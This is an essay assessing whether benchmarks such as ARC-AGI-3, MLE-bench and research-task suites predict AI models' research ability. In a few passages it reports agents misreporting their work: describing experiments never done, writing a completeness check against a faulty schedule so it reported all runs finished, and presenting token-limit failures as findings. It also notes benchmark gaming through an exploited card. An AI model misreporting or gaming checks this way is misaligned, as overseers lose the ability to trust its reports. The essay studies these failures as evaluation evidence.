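The average covers a chosen range of tasks, such as everything people can learn to do. ω_T is the value the assessor places on reaching a given level of skill at task T. C is a *curriculum*, meaning any course of experience that gets the system to that level, and p_C is the curriculum's probability.

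GD is the *generalisation difficulty*, the share of the final solution that goes beyond the simplest method that works on the practice material. If the test only repeats what the system practised, GD is 0 and the system gets no credit, however well it does. P is prior knowledge, the share of the solution the system has before it starts learning. E is experience, the amount of relevant information it receives while learning. E can be greater than 1, because a slow learner may need to see the same thing many times. Chollet defines all three using the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the solution.

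Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard. Set ω and p to 1, and let GD be 0.6 for both:

| System | Prior knowledge (P) | Experience (E) | 0.6 / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

A tournament between them would end in a tie, but the formula gives A five times B's score because B started with more of the answer and still needed about six times as much practice. If both had to learn another new game from a few rounds, A would probably do better.

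A doctoral student starting on an open problem has no worked solutions to study, and each failed experiment may take weeks, so a student who learns more from each failure should get further. Exam results are weaker evidence of this ability in a model than in a person, because a developer can give the model any amount of practice.

One could reasonably object that a laboratory needn't care how a system acquired its skill. A model that can run ten thousand simulated experiments overnight can do well even if it learns very little from each one. Efficiency should matter most when experience is slow or expensive, as it is when each experiment requires training a large model.

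The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) argues that the everyday idea of intelligence is too broad to reduce to learning efficiency, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. This disagreement over the word matters little for forecasting, because a measure of learning efficiency could predict research ability even if intelligence includes much more.

### Three generations of ARC-AGI

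Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a language model, because no general method can find the shortest program for a solution and nobody knows how much of a given solution already appears in trillions of tokens of training text. Chollet therefore built a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, that tries to hold prior knowledge and experience roughly constant so that differences in score reflect differences in learning.

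*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which a rule such as "fill in every closed shape" turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only *core knowledge*, such as counting and the idea of an object, which children generally have by age four. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

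ARC-AGI-1 was meant to block memorisation. Each task has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve another, and its three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. This worked for about five years. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved roughly 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, and language models that answered directly still did poorly as they got larger. Language models first made big gains in late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned at length before answering.

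ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, still uses grid puzzles, but they require several steps of reasoning, which makes a rule harder to find by blind search. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the original. At least two untrained people solved each task, while the best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the tasks.

Both versions turned out to be vulnerable to practice on a huge scale, a form of training on the test task. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could do this. A model generates new puzzles in the same style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, little in the private test is really new to the model.

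The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects this has happened, perhaps unintentionally. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC uses those codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. So the model had almost certainly seen ARC data in training, although this doesn't show how much its score depended on that data.

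ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and has at most seven kinds of move, including undo and clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers took several precautions against shortcuts. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. They also required that random play have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving any level except the tutorials. Only 25 games are public, and the 110 private ones deliberately use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

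### Scoring by the number of moves

A system that tries everything will eventually stumble on a solution, so ARC-AGI-3 also counts moves. If a person needs h moves to finish a level and a model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h / a)²

A model that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 scores (10/100)² = 1%. Without the square, it would score 10%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the last is worth 5/15 of the total and the first is worth 1/15.

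The 1% example illustrates the formula but could not occur in an official run. To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many moves as the typical person, so a model that needed 100 moves would score zero. Any level a model finishes earns at least (1/5)² = 4%. A total score of 0.5% therefore means that the model finished at most an eighth of the levels, weighted by importance, so it is failing almost all of the games rather than solving most of them slowly.

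ARC Prize has changed the human baseline since it previewed the games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize originally compared models with the second-best person on each level. That baseline partly rewarded luck, because in at least one level players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could put the lowest move count out of reach. ARC Prize now compares models with the median person. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a test-taker who beats the baseline on nearly every level can make up for one bad level. Together, the changes raised both human and model scores by about half a percentage point.

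"Median person" can still mislead, because the median covers only people who finished the level. ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. In the published data for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players of one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The private games are harder. An ordinary person who took the whole test would score far below 100%, so matching the baseline is harder than "median person" suggests.

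The count also leaves out reasoning, so a model can write pages of it before each move without lowering its score. This follows Chollet's idea fairly closely, since moves are the model's experience of the game, but a model can be efficient on this measure while using an enormous amount of computation.

### From below 1% to almost 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the frontier models, 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and describes what went wrong in 160 recorded games. Both models often identified what a button did but not what it was for. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout.

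In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the opening level in 37 moves while working from a wrong theory of what clicking did. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but it did on the next, where Opus stuck to its theory and never recovered. A model can therefore do well on a single level without having learned the game.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. It says people are still more efficient than brute-force methods, but that a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people do once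 it understands how a game works.

With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. OpenAI's features also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and compress the history when it gets too long. Both scores come from the same model playing the same games, so the 37-point gap is mostly due to memory rather than Astra's ability to infer a rule.

The scores at different reasoning settings support this. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at the lowest. Oddly, it scored higher with reasoning switched off (35.2%) than at the lowest setting. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the reply, which the standard harness keeps.

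The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it treats every model the same way. OpenAI's is probably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people also kept their memories between moves. It is also closer to how a laboratory would use the model. But a harness can also raise a score in ways that don't carry over to other games. Researchers at Duke University built one using a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's memory features weren't written for particular games, and Astra's score covers 55 private games.

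Astra used moves efficiently, but its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize calls the result a major advance but does not call it artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. It said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system had this ability. The games are small and self-contained, the same move always has the same effect, and each level has a fixed goal. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which the games don't test.

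The result counts against a claim Chollet and his co-authors made in January 2026, that models could reason well only in subjects their training covered thoroughly, whereas people's reasoning has no such limit. Astra learned games that had no words or familiar objects, and did so faster than people. The claim could still be true if Astra had practised on a great many similar games, a possibility the foundation's own paper warned about. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so I would treat the result as good evidence of efficient learning in games of this kind, and weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks in general.

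### Whether a solved puzzle means a learned rule

Counting moves doesn't reveal what a model has learned. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, describe two systems that both fail at first and later reach the same correct answer. One works out why its first idea failed and changes the faulty part, while the other keeps generating new ideas until one works. To distinguish them, Kim and Kim would deliberately change the task or the evidence. If the colours change but the rule doesn't, the system should behave the same way. If new evidence contradicts one part of its theory, the system should revise that part.

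*PotARCin*, from September 2026, tries something similar with the older puzzles. It borrows the idea of potemkin understanding and asks whether a model that can solve a puzzle can also use its rule in other ways. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the model had to do five things:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it, with no mistakes
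- make up a new example
- repair a corrupted example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

Other programs generated the examples and checked the answers. Five models took the test, mostly at low reasoning settings:

| Model | Solved the ordinary puzzle | Passed all five other uses | Expected if the five were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
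| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

The last column is the *independence baseline*, the product of a model's five separate pass rates. For Gemini, that is 0.792 × 0.759 × 0.880 × 0.858 × 0.882 = 0.40. Its actual result is higher because a task that is easy in one form tends to be easy in the others.

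Much of the drop from the first column to the second arises because occasional slips add up over five exercises. A test-taker who understood every rule but slipped on one exercise in ten would pass all five only 59% of the time. To separate such slips from real gaps in understanding, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different uses of a rule, and in 20.2% of trials with five repeats of the same use. Varying the uses therefore reveals some failures that repetition misses, but the difference is only about 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1 to 10.5.

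The study also reports that when a model had written a correct program but got another exercise wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. How often models made such mistakes is more useful to know. From the published counts, models that had written a correct program still misjudged about 7% of the pairs, and got about 16% of their own new examples and 10% of the backwards problems wrong. A person who could program the rule would presumably do better, but nobody gave people the same exercises.

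The change in ranking matters more for forecasting. Kimi was the worst of the five models at the ordinary puzzles, yet it passed all five other uses almost twice as often as MiniMax and about as often as Claude. If research depends on using an idea in several ways, the ordinary score would have ranked these models wrongly.

The models did much worse on 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote. They solved 17% to 64% of these in the ordinary form, and passed all five other uses on only 1% to 8%. Some of the models had probably trained on the public puzzles, which may explain part of the drop, but the new puzzles were also harder. The researchers checked only that at least one colleague could solve each one. These failure rates probably don't describe the best current models, because all five models tested are older than Astra, and the three on ARC-AGI-3's launch leaderboard scored 0.5% or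 less there.

### Getting better with practice

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes people a few minutes, whereas a researcher accumulates lessons over months. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests learning over a longer period by having a model repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game in which players explore a wilderness and pursue objectives over a long campaign. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains that the game is obscure enough for models not to have memorised it, and that it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor spatial reasoning shouldn't hold them back. The model's weights stay fixed, but it can take notes and read them before the next attempt.

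Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that, as of July, models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below expert players. In August, Epoch AI added that the models weren't bad at the game to begin with, but didn't get much better.

Astra has since got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to an October update summarised in Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that lists this researcher's reports. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI has now banned. Finding the card was clever, but it is weak evidence of how well Astra learns from practice.

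A model's score on a game doesn't measure how much the model learned by playing it. A model that scores 15 on its first attempt and 15 on its thirtieth has learned nothing from 29 games, while one that climbs from 5 to 12 has learned a lot but would still rank lower on a leaderboard. A model that already has a perfect score has no room to improve. Scores can also rise sharply from one model to the next even when no single model improves by playing. For example, within a few months, leading models went from barely being able to win the card game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at its easiest setting.

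### Whether efficient learners make better researchers

None of these benchmarks comes with evidence that models with higher scores do better research. The closest thing is a historical argument in the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, which credits ARC-AGI-1 with detecting the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, before they made coding agents commercially successful. This counts in the benchmark's favour, but it is a single episode, described by the benchmark's own makers, and it concerns a new type of model. It doesn't show that a reasoning model that beats another at ARC puzzles will also do better research.

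Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 0.18% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, yet it rebuilt a large program almost perfectly on MirrorCode. Anyone who had used its game score to predict its performance on long technical projects would have been badly wrong. Rebuilding a program isn't research, because the original shows exactly what the result should be, but a lot of research consists of similar work.

High scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. Astra is far better than earlier models at ARC-AGI-3, but it is also better at advanced mathematics and many other things, as a new generation usually is. These simultaneous gains can't show that learning efficiency caused the progress elsewhere. Comparing models of the same generation would help, but ARC-AGI-3 could barely rank them before September because every leading model scored close to zero. If Astra's rivals soon reach 99% as well, the benchmark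 will again be barely able to rank them.

Epoch AI lists learning on the fly and automating AI research as separate open questions, which seems right. The games test part of what research requires, because a player has to form a theory and test it without instructions. But each move gets an immediate and reliable response, and finishing a level confirms that the player has reached the goal. A researcher may wait weeks for an ambiguous result, and then has to decide whether the theory or the experiment was wrong.

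## Whether general benchmarks predict performance on machine learning research tasks

Some benchmarks require a model to run its own experiments and interpret the results. Most of them cover machine learning, because an agent can do that kind of research entirely on a computer and a program can often measure the outcome. Researchers can use them to check whether models that score higher on general benchmarks also do better research, at least on tasks that take hours or days.

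### Seven research benchmarks

Old contests are the easiest tasks to score, and MLE-bench tests agents on 75 of them from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) moved closer to real research in *ResearchGym*. They took five conference papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to invent their own. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) went further in *Into the Unknown* and asked scientists for unpublished studies.

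| Benchmark | The agent's task | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solve hand-made research engineering problems | Comparison with human experts, whose level is set at 1 |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 Kaggle competitions | Share of competitions with a medal-winning result |
| PaperBench | Reproduce a published paper from scratch | A list of criteria developed with the paper's authors |
| AIRS-Bench | Solve 20 problems from research papers without any starting code | Comparison with the best published result |
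| PostTrainBench | Train four base models to do well on seven benchmarks | The trained models' scores |
| ResearchGym | Beat the older methods in five papers | Comparison with the paper's own method |
| Into the Unknown | Carry out and write up a follow-up study | Conditions set by a scientist |

Agents now do well on MLE-bench. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Pro² Agent* medal-winning results in 70.7% of the competitions within the usual 24 hours and 76.0% within 48. An earlier system built on DeepSeek-R1 reached 29.3%. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) object in *FML-bench* that Kaggle-style tasks mostly test engineering, such as preparing data and training standard models, and neglect fundamental problems such as generalisation. That description is fair, although much machine learning research consists of such engineering.

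On AIRS-Bench, the score for each task is

(φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_best) − φ(s_min)), with φ(s) = −log₁₀|s − s_opt|

where s is the agent's result, s_min the worst result from any agent, s_best the best published result and s_opt the best possible one. Suppose the worst agent is 50% accurate, the best published method 95%, and a new agent 90%. The three values of φ are 0.30, 1.30 and 1.00, so the new agent scores 0.70. Without the logarithm it would score 0.89, even though it makes twice as many errors as the published method. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, report an average of 0.729 for an agent built on an open model with 27 billion parameters.

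PostTrainBench is harder. An agent has to choose the data and training method that will make a base model good at, say, competition mathematics, so being good at mathematics isn't enough. Claude Fable 5 has the best result in Chen and colleagues' comparison, at 41.8%. The developers' own tuned versions of the same base models average 51.1%.

Into the Unknown tested nine agents on 15 research projects. Ten scientists, mostly from American national laboratories, proposed the projects as follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and machine learning for science. For each project, the agent got the original paper, its code and its data, and wrote a new paper. To pass, a submission had to be honest, complete and good enough for the scientist who proposed the project. None of the 135 submissions passed. In 114 of them, the agent broke at least one honesty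 condition, for example by describing work it had never done. GPT-6 Astra met all the honesty conditions on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the agents never did.

A pass rate of zero makes the agents look worse than they are, because missing one condition is enough to fail. The share of conditions met is more informative. Astra met 84% of the conditions about the research itself, and the weakest agent, GLM-5.3, met 44%. Astra also graded all the submissions, including its own, so its measured lead may be somewhat too large. No scientists attempted the same tasks, so it isn't clear how many human papers would pass.

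Five models appear in both this study and Chen and colleagues' PostTrainBench results:

| Model | PostTrainBench | Research conditions met in Into the Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0% | 52.9% |

The five models rank in the same order on both kinds of research, except for the top two, and the correlation is 0.71. Five models are too few to establish much, but the similarity is encouraging because the two kinds of research are so different. If results on different research benchmarks were completely unrelated, no general score could predict them all.

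### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker models

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides the best early evidence that general benchmarks are predictive. The researchers collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, school arithmetic and short programming tasks. The first principal component of these scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three for about 97%. The researchers interpreted the three components as general ability, reasoning and programming.

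They then modelled a more complex skill as an S-shaped function of the components:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃))

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's scores on the components, and the researchers estimate α and the weights β from models that have already taken both kinds of test. The S shape allows for slow progress at first, then fast progress, then a levelling off near the maximum.

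Ruan and colleagues estimated the weights for AgentBench and AgentBoard, which test models as agents, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. The formula still predicted GPT-4's scores accurately. Programming ability mattered most, so an average that gives law and history as much weight as code would probably have been less accurate.

This was a demanding test, because GPT-4 was far better than any model used to derive the formula. But GPT-4 was also much better at almost everything, so it was fairly easy to predict that it would beat weaker models as an agent. Neither benchmark tested research, and all the models predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning to train agents.

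### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict the performance of models that didn't exist yet. They first checked which measure best predicted the scores of 38 models on six exam-style benchmarks, fitting the relationship on older models and testing it on newer ones. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points with the first principal component of the other benchmarks, 8.0 with Chatbot Arena ratings, 10.2 with training computation and 14.6 with release date alone. General scores therefore predicted performance on these benchmarks much better than release dates did.

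The forecast for agents had two steps. First, a straight line extrapolated the best models' Arena ratings to a future date. Then an S-shaped curve converted the extrapolated rating into a benchmark score. The forecast used Arena ratings because almost every leading model had one, while most companies no longer disclosed how much computation they had used.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026 of 54% with a simple harness and 87% with the best one. OpenAI reported that the best actual score in February was 80.9%. The 87% forecast was good for a year ahead, considering that a strong harness running Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earlier scored 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for models that reason at length, but this one was too high. One likely reason is that their curve levelled off at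 100%, although the benchmark's flawed tasks made that score unlikely.

Of their agent benchmarks, only RE-Bench was devoted to machine learning research. They forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and the expert level of 1 around December 2026. The 95% interval for that second date ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with the forecast. They had RE-Bench scores for only eight leading models.

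Even an accurate forecast of this kind shows only that general scores and agent scores keep rising together. Of two models released in the same month, the one with the higher general score may still be the worse agent.

### Why some studies find no correlation

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the opposite of what Ruan and colleagues found. It compares about a dozen models' scores on five general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming with their scores on four agent benchmarks. Most of the correlations were weak, and more than half were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 had scores spanning 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on school arithmetic, yet as a programming agent it did about as well as two models that scored above 92.

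Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but that figure is inflated because its models come from several years. Most of Qin and colleagues' models come from the same period and have similar exam scores, which lowers correlations. A correlation of 0.8 among models whose MMLU scores have a standard deviation of 15 points would shrink to 0.09 among models with a standard deviation of 1 point. In a sample of ten such models, the correlation would be negative about 40% of the time by chance. The study's 20 correlations also come from the same few models, so one unusual model, such as GLM-4.5, can make several of them negative at once.

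Both results can be correct because MMLU separates 2025 models from 2022 models much better than it separates 2025 models from each other.

Later training is probably also a real cause. Qin and colleagues took the exam scores from base models and the agent scores from versions that developers had trained further, which can add skills the earlier exam didn't measure. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) added such skills deliberately. They generated 555 small machine learning research tasks, had GPT-5 attempt them, and trained smaller models on its better attempts. The average score of Qwen3-14B on MLAgentBench, another research benchmark, rose from 0.13 to 0.42. Scores varied a lot between runs, but smaller Qwen models improved too. Developers can therefore raise research scores without changing general ability much, and they can train models for exams in the same way.

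Correlations for the newest models seem to lie between the two extremes. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench Verified across 34 models up to March 2026. Its figures imply that a GPQA score predicts a SWE-bench Verified score only to within about 23 points either way. Google's models typically did better on the science questions than their programming scores implied, and Anthropic's did worse, so knowing which company made a model would improve the forecast.

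The correlation can also depend on which models are included. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific ideas, compares a model's "static" score with how much it gains from working as an agent. The correlation was 0.70 across 28 open models. Adding 30 proprietary models lowered it to 0.31, and adding five leading models from 2026 lowered it to 0.18. This could be a ceiling effect, since a model that already scores near the top has little left to gain.

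### Exam questions about research

A multiple-choice test can still predict performance well if its questions are drawn from the kind of work being predicted. Qin and colleagues converted records of successful agent work into questions that a base model can answer. For example, the model might be given the first steps of a software repair and have to choose the best next step. Scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with scores on SWE-bench Verified, while MMLU scores did not.

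However, the comparison favours the new test. Qin and colleagues took some questions from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark related to the one they were predicting, and fewer models had scores on both tests. The correlation also became stronger when they dropped questions with very long texts, a choice they would need to check on new models. Even so, the result suggests that a test's content matters more than its format.

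Keeping the subject the same would isolate the difference between exam questions and research questions. OpenAI's FrontierScience has an Olympiad set and a Research set. According to Lee and colleagues, experts write the questions, and graders compare the answers with a reference solution or an expert's list of criteria.

Exam questions can be good predictors of performance on research questions even if models score lower on the research questions. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on exam questions and 10%, 20% and 30% on research questions. The average gap is 50 points, but both sets of questions rank the models in the same order. If the research scores were instead 20%, 30% and 10%, the average gap would be the same, but the correlation would be −0.5. A laboratory that chose the model with the highest exam score would then get the one with the lowest research score.

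### Skills that exams leave out

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested whether their GPT-5 agent failed for lack of good ideas. They told it the central idea of each withheld method, without code or details, but it still didn't beat the older methods on any task. On one task, it understood that it should train a model to generate artificial experience for another system to learn from, but the generator never produced any data. The agent had only one run per task with these hints, so the experiment can't show how much the ideas helped, but it does show that knowing what to try wasn't enough.

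The agents also had trouble telling when something had gone wrong. One spent more than 55 messages monitoring a training run that had stalled. In another test, where agents could run several experiments at once, an agent took empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled all three jobs after 52 minutes.

Lee and colleagues found similar problems in newer models. They read the records of 64 submissions and judged that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against the faulty schedule instead of the original plan, so the program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete.

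An exam gives a model little chance to make this kind of mistake, because the examiner decides what counts as finished and checks the answer. In people, an exam score may still indicate carefulness, since careless students tend to lose marks and to make careless mistakes in the laboratory too. Testing is needed to establish whether exam scores and carefulness are also related in models. The newer models in Lee and colleagues' study differ a lot in how honestly they report their work.

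### Differences between runs

The same model can do very well on one attempt at a research task and fail completely on another. In ResearchGym, GPT-5 tried each of the five tasks three times. Its average result was 0.39 times that of the published method, but its best result on each task averaged 0.76 times. One run on a task about explaining predictions from time series scored 0.589, well above the published method's 0.463. None of the other 14 runs beat even the older methods.

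Cai and colleagues ran GPT-5 up to 256 times on each of their 555 tasks. The model consistently improved on the starting code in 31.5% of the tasks and never did in 35.1%. In the remaining third, it succeeded only in some runs, so a single attempt would have been a poor guide to its ability.

The number of attempts can also change which model looks best. On the research problems in *FrontierCS* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 led on a single attempt with 29.4 points, one more than GPT-5.1. With the best of five attempts, GPT-5.1 led with 47.2 and Opus 4.5 came fourth with 44.5. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether someone can make five attempts and tell which is best.

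Random differences between runs make a predictor look worse than it is. If chance accounts for half of the variance in single-run research scores, a true correlation of 0.7 will appear as 0.7 × √0.5 = 0.49. Averaging five runs per model reduces chance's share of the variance to a sixth and raises the correlation to 0.64. Some of the weak correlations between exams and agent benchmarks may therefore reflect too few runs.

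### The effect of the harness

Chen and colleagues list four MLE-bench results from agents built on Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The scores range from 50.7% to 64.4%, although some of the agents also had better hardware. Two systems built on different models tied at 70.7% in 24 hours. One used Claude Opus 4.7, while the other, Chen and colleagues' own, used the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash for most of the work and Gemini 3.1 Pro to supervise it.

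They also ran a fairer comparison on 22 of the competitions, with the same models, tools and time limits. A simple harness that repeatedly revised its code reached medal level in 30.3% of cases within five tested solutions. Their harness, which first works out what makes a problem difficult and then tests possible remedies one at a time, reached 66.7%. Developers have an interest in their own system doing well, but a weak baseline alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

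Choosing experiments better can also help. Foster and colleagues' agent proposed 15 changes at each step, and the same model chose which one to try. This raised its AIRS-Bench score from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could also run small pilot experiments before choosing, it had less time left for full experiments but chose them better, and the score was 0.729.

Pimpale and colleagues saw an even larger effect in software engineering, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. Because the model was the same, no exam score could have predicted both results. A forecast of research performance has to specify the harness, and a study of which models do better research should run every model in the same harness or in several.

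### How few models there are

The calculation for the uncertainty in a correlation r from n models uses a transformed value:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.6 among ten models, z is 0.69 and its standard error is 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.89. Ten models therefore can't distinguish a useless predictor from an excellent one. More models narrow the interval slowly:

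| Number of independent models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 160 | 0.49 to 0.69 |

For related models, the true uncertainty is larger still. Testing each model more often removes noise from its score but doesn't add any models.

Ruan and colleagues thought 10 to 20 models were enough for many predictions. That is reasonable when the models range from very weak to very strong, but it isn't enough for comparing this year's leading models. Research benchmarks are too expensive for most groups to test many more. A single evaluation by Foster and colleagues, with ten runs on each of 20 tasks, required 200 high-end GPUs for 24 hours. Into the Unknown covers nine agents, so an exam's correlation with their results would have to exceed 0.66 before its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

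## Test scores compared with research work inside organisations

An organisation can test whether a model can do its research by giving the model some of that research. Its staff can recognise good work, so they can grade results that no program could check. Epoch AI has tried this with its own work, while OpenAI and Anthropic have studied what their researchers already delegate to agents. These studies cover too few models to give a precise correlation with test scores, but they are the nearest equivalent to the job records that employers use to check a hiring test.

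### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI started with an informal trial in February 2026, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Anson Ho, a researcher there, chose three tasks that people at Epoch AI had already done, mostly from his own work, and tried to get AI to do them. Claude Code had to rebuild the web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The page worked, but many of its predictions were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from data that Ho supplied. After about forty comments over two rounds of feedback, Ho still thought it would be easier to start again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one of them but made up the footnotes.

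By then GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. Ho's explanation is that benchmarks need clean tasks with clear endings, which are rare in real jobs. He also expected AI to take longer to master the article task than the web interface task, although he finds the article task easier.

In a larger test that followed in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee, one attempt at each task, and no human help.

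In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI staff graded the models' work by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be content to leave the task to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They may have met the easier requirements, so this score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

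The failure that matters most for research came when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

A mistake like this can reverse a result. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time when it finishes but runs out of tokens in 40% of its runs, while another always finishes and is right 70% of the time. They would score 54% and 70% in the experiment, and the more accurate model would rank second. To catch the mistake, a researcher has to ask why so many answers are missing, which exams rarely require.

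People may also find Epoch AI's standard hard to meet. A new employee with one attempt and nobody to ask would probably miss some requirements. Epoch AI also drops tasks that models have learned to do. For example, it removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The remaining tasks are harder, so it is less surprising that every model fails them.

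### Two models with the same general score

In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, but they tied on the work tasks. Open models, which generally trail on benchmarks, struggled even with well-defined work. So benchmark scores did help separate strong models from weak ones.

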